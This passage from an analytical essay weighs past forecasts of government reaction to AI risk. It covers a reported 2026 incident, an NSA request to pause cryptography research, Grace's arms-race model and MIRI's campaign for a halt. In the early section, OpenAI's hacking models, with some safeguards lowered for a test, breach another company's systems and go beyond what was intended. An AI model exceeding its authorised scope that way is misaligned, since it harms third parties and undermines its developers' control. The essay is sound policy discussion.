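| Early enough to act on | Probably, since the damage was limited |
| Vivid | No. Nobody died, and ordinary services kept running |
| Sudden | Yes, though similar disclosures soon followed |
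| Unexpected | For the public, yes. Researchers had warned of it for years |
| Clearly caused by AI | Yes, because the companies said so themselves |
| Turns people against further development | Partly |
| A response is ready to adopt | Partly, in the EU |

Attribution was surprisingly successful. OpenAI announced that its own product had carried out the breach, when it could easily have kept quiet or blamed human hackers. By contrast, investigators may never establish whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

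The reaction was less clear. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported "fresh calls for curbs on the technology". But Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, the head of the hacked company, Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation and called for "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI likewise argued that models good at hacking help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. If they are right about defence, as they may well be, each new AI hacking incident will also give people a reason to buy more AI, and fear of the technology won't lead to support for restraining it.

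People can also disagree about what the breaches mean. An earlier forum post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, proposed the demanding standard that developers catch a model subverting security in a way that only makes sense if it is misaligned and trying to escape. OpenAI's models had been told to hack, with some of their usual safeguards lowered for the test. One can see the breaches as models ignoring their developers' limits, or as hacking models going further than intended because the test environment was poorly contained, in which case the remedy is better containment.

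The pseudonymous writer Gwern said of Microsoft's misbehaving chatbot in 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people can disagree about whether an incident is a warning or a minor bug (quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). Shah's boat-racing example is similar. This disagreement is probably the hardest part of the problem, since a virus that fills hospitals leaves much less room for interpretation.

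Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland both forecast the chance of a warning shot in comments under Soares's post. If the breaches do count as one, Larsen was too sceptical, since he had given less than 10%. Lifland had given 75%. Replacing that with 100% in his calculation raises the chance that warning shots turn a disaster into a good outcome from 0.66% to about 0.9% (0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05). The result stays below 1% because the other three factors lower it more than the 75% did.

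### The NSA and research on encryption

Another branch of government seems to have moved faster. On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) says in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency made the request weeks earlier. The NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' unpublished results had apparently suggested that the encryption protecting banks and private messages might fail sooner than expected.

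The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA has since disputed the story and denied that it is holding AI back (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

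The two sides disagree about what happened, so the episode is weak evidence. If the newspaper is right, it fits Kulveit's expectation that governments will react to AI once it threatens the state. Encryption protects the government's own secrets, and its code-breakers already understood the danger. They acted before any harm occurred, without a new law, and asked two profitable companies to stop doing something. That is much closer to AI coordination than anything in the laws of California or New York.

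This restraint is also very narrow. The NSA was reportedly worried about one application of AI and had no objection to more powerful models in general. Companies can refuse a request more easily than a law, and their statement fell short of what the agency reportedly wanted. The NSA also cannot ask Chinese developers to stop, and it might have preferred the research to continue if it had found a weakness in foreign codes.

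### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: no coordinated reaction in advance | Laws in the EU and three American states, none limiting capability | Wrong about activity, undecided about results |
| Yudkowsky: perhaps a talk between two cabinet officials | A joint statement by two presidents | Too low |
| Shulman: unenforced principles while everyone builds | True between countries, but the EU can fine companies | Mostly right |
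| Martin: neglect, then sudden bans | Earlier attention than he imagined, and no general ban | Undecided |
| Ngo: governments readily restrict new technology | Mostly duties to report and publish | Mostly wrong so far |
| Soares: warning shots change little | Requests for information after the breaches | Right so far |

The table oversimplifies Yudkowsky's forecast. He compared governments' preparation for AI with their preparation for pandemics before 2020, which looked respectable on paper. The United States had a playbook and the highest preparedness score in the world. If AI laws turn out to be no more useful than the playbook was, he will have been right in the sense he cared about. But he underestimated how much governments would do, since the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI laws since his forecast.

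His other rule, that governments will do exactly the wrong thing in some unforeseeable way, is nearly impossible to score because any large body of policy contains something absurd. A critic could cite the research exemption, or the sale of chips in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. We learn little about AI from a forecast that fits every government at all times.

Ngo's suggestion has fared worse than one might have expected from the history of nuclear power or genetic engineering. The clearest evidence for it is from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. But the authority used an existing privacy law, so the case fits at least as well with the narrower rule from the testing failure, that agencies use their existing powers in the usual way. The chip controls show that the United States will accept losses to restrict AI, but only in other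 countries.

Shulman's forecast was the most accurate. Governments signed declarations at summits and companies kept building AI, which is very close to what he described. His analogy would need adjusting for the EU, which enforces its principles with inspectors and fines. That makes a real difference within the EU, but it does not help with the race between the United States and China, which was the subject of his comparison.

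For Soares, four and a half months is a short time. In 2022, an adviser told him in a reply that campaigners outside effective altruism consider it normal for a major reform to take six to ten years and several failed attempts. The American ban on funding gain-of-function research came more than five years after the pandemic began. A slow response to the breaches is therefore weak evidence about whether governments will eventually respond, but good evidence about whether they would respond in time if AI became dangerous within a year or two.

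The first half of Martin's forecast already looks inaccurate. He expected attitudes to change "for no obvious reason" after a run of small disasters. In 2023 they changed before any disaster, and the obvious reason was a chatbot that anyone could try. The second half can't be judged yet because it describes something that would happen near the end.

### Grace and Barnett on society's response

That shift in opinion surprised many people who worried about AI, though two of them had argued that it shouldn't. One was Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published a month after ChatGPT appeared, she complained of a double standard in which people who would happily spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence dismissed slowing AI down because it meant coordinating a lot of people.

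She pointed out that societies routinely hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and geoengineering. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have also adopted similar rules on cloning and gene editing without a treaty. She argued that coordination often just means many people separately deciding against something.

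Much of her list supports Ngo's rule, but the list has the same limitation. Many of these technologies needed a regulator's approval before use, so officials could slow them by doing nothing, whereas slowing AI development requires officials to act. AI also offers much larger profits than cloning does. But many rich countries held back nuclear power even though it was valuable and strategically important.

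Her most useful argument concerns the supposed arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses 1 unit, but if only one builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both build. She then considers a version in which building AI has a 50% chance of destroying both players, who would lose 10 units each.

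The model is easy to extend to any chance of disaster, *p*. A player who builds while the other holds back can expect

10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*,

compared with 0 if both hold back. So building alone pays only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player is building anyway, building too gives −10*p* − 1 and holding back gives −10, so it pays to join in unless *p* is above 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player should copy the other. Mutual restraint is then stable, and so is a race.

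Grace says her numbers are made up, and the most important one, for how bad extinction would be, is probably too low, since extinction is surely worse than coming second. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units and the prize stays at 10, building alone gives 9 − 110*p*, which is worth doing only if *p* is below about 8%. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys she cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%. A government that accepted that estimate would be close to the point where it should stop racing if its rival did. It would still want to race if its rival raced, because in this model a second builder adds no danger.

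The model leaves open whether governments can be persuaded of the danger. Grace thought people were much easier to convince than her friends assumed. Some strangers she talked to were worried too, including a make-up artist at a cosmetics shop and a driver in Santiago. She had also written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and the hundred or so who replied answered much as Americans would. These are anecdotes, but events soon supported her view. In October 2022, a prediction market cited in a comment on Soares's post gave only a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

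That November, Matthew Barnett concluded that stories about AI disaster had usually assumed an inattentive humanity, and that this assumption was now false. In a single year there had been a summit, hearings in Congress, an open letter asking for a pause and Biden's executive order, all while AI was still fairly harmless. He thought this response was due to impressive language models rather than the efforts of effective altruists. He expected the rules to get stricter as the systems got stronger, because people do think ahead, often listen to experts, and naturally care about not being killed.

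He forecast a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements to test the most powerful models for deception. He worried more about bad rules than missing ones, and gave the example of a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks even for people who weren't infringing copyright. He therefore wanted effective altruists to work on making regulation better and leave getting it passed to ordinary politics.

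Barnett was right that society would pay attention, but Biden's order, one of his main pieces of evidence, lasted less than fifteen months before the next president cancelled it on his first day in office. Aaron Bergman, whom Barnett quoted, had judged that a federal response this good would have seemed about 1% likely in 2018. The state laws have partly replaced the order, so Barnett's forecast for 2035 may still come true. But he assumed that attention accumulates, and American policy on both AI and gain-of-function research has depended heavily on who won the last election.

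### Why MIRI began to campaign for a halt

MIRI, where pessimism about governments was strongest, now spends much of its effort trying to persuade them. This would have seemed odd in 2022. A commenter defending Soares explained that he placed less hope in governments and more in companies. The commenter said that relying on governments would require clear signs that outsiders could get at least one to perform better than any government ever had.

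In March 2023 Yudkowsky declined to sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* magazine that large training runs should be banned worldwide and indefinitely. MIRI followed in January 2024 with a new strategy that put policy first, public communication second and its own technical research third. A few months later it said its goal was to get the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI everywhere.

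The strategy gives two reasons. MIRI had concluded that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. It also thought that ChatGPT had changed what people were willing to discuss, and that meaningful government action looked more likely than before. So its members revised the inference somewhat, but they still expected persuasion to be very hard and described it as the most viable path left.

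The first reason, lost confidence in alignment research, could have been enough on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MIRI once gave alignment research a 5% chance of preventing disaster and a government halt a 1% chance. If its estimate for alignment research then fell to 0.5%, a halt would become the more promising option even if MIRI's view of governments had not changed. A pessimist's decision to lobby governments is therefore weak evidence that he has become more hopeful about them. MIRI's own account is better evidence, and it shows a small increase in hope.

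AI development had also become easier to control. Ngo had remarked in the later session with Yudkowsky in 2021 that international limits on computing power seemed much more promising than they had before modern machine learning, when progress appeared to depend on clever ideas. By 2024 the strongest models needed huge buildings full of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, and inspectors can find such buildings.

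In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares propose that governments gather the most advanced chips into places that inspectors can monitor. They suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also ban research into more efficient AI methods, since these would let a small hidden cluster do the work of a large one. Countries would have to be willing to use force to uphold the agreement, including against countries that never signed it.

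The very low limit follows from how Yudkowsky sees the danger. The commenter who defended Soares quoted Yudkowsky's comparison of AGI to a machine that produces more gold as you turn up a dial, then sets fire to the atmosphere at some unknown setting. Nuclear weapons don't work this way. A cautious government that doesn't know the setting has to stop well short of it and give up a lot of gold that would have been safe to take. This makes the agreement harder to win support for than almost any arms treaty.

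The book cites the Cold War as a reason for hope. Many sensible people in the 1950s expected a nuclear war that didn't come, partly because leaders on both sides understood that they would lose everything in it. Ngo had used the same history against Yudkowsky four years earlier. He said that if a Yudkowsky of the 1930s had been told how the next eighty years would go with nuclear weapons, he would have called the story "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky half agreed, and said that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. But the evidence of danger was clearer for the leaders of the 1950s, who had photographs of Hiroshima, than it is for the officials MIRI wants to persuade, who have a few break-ins at software companies that experts interpret differently.
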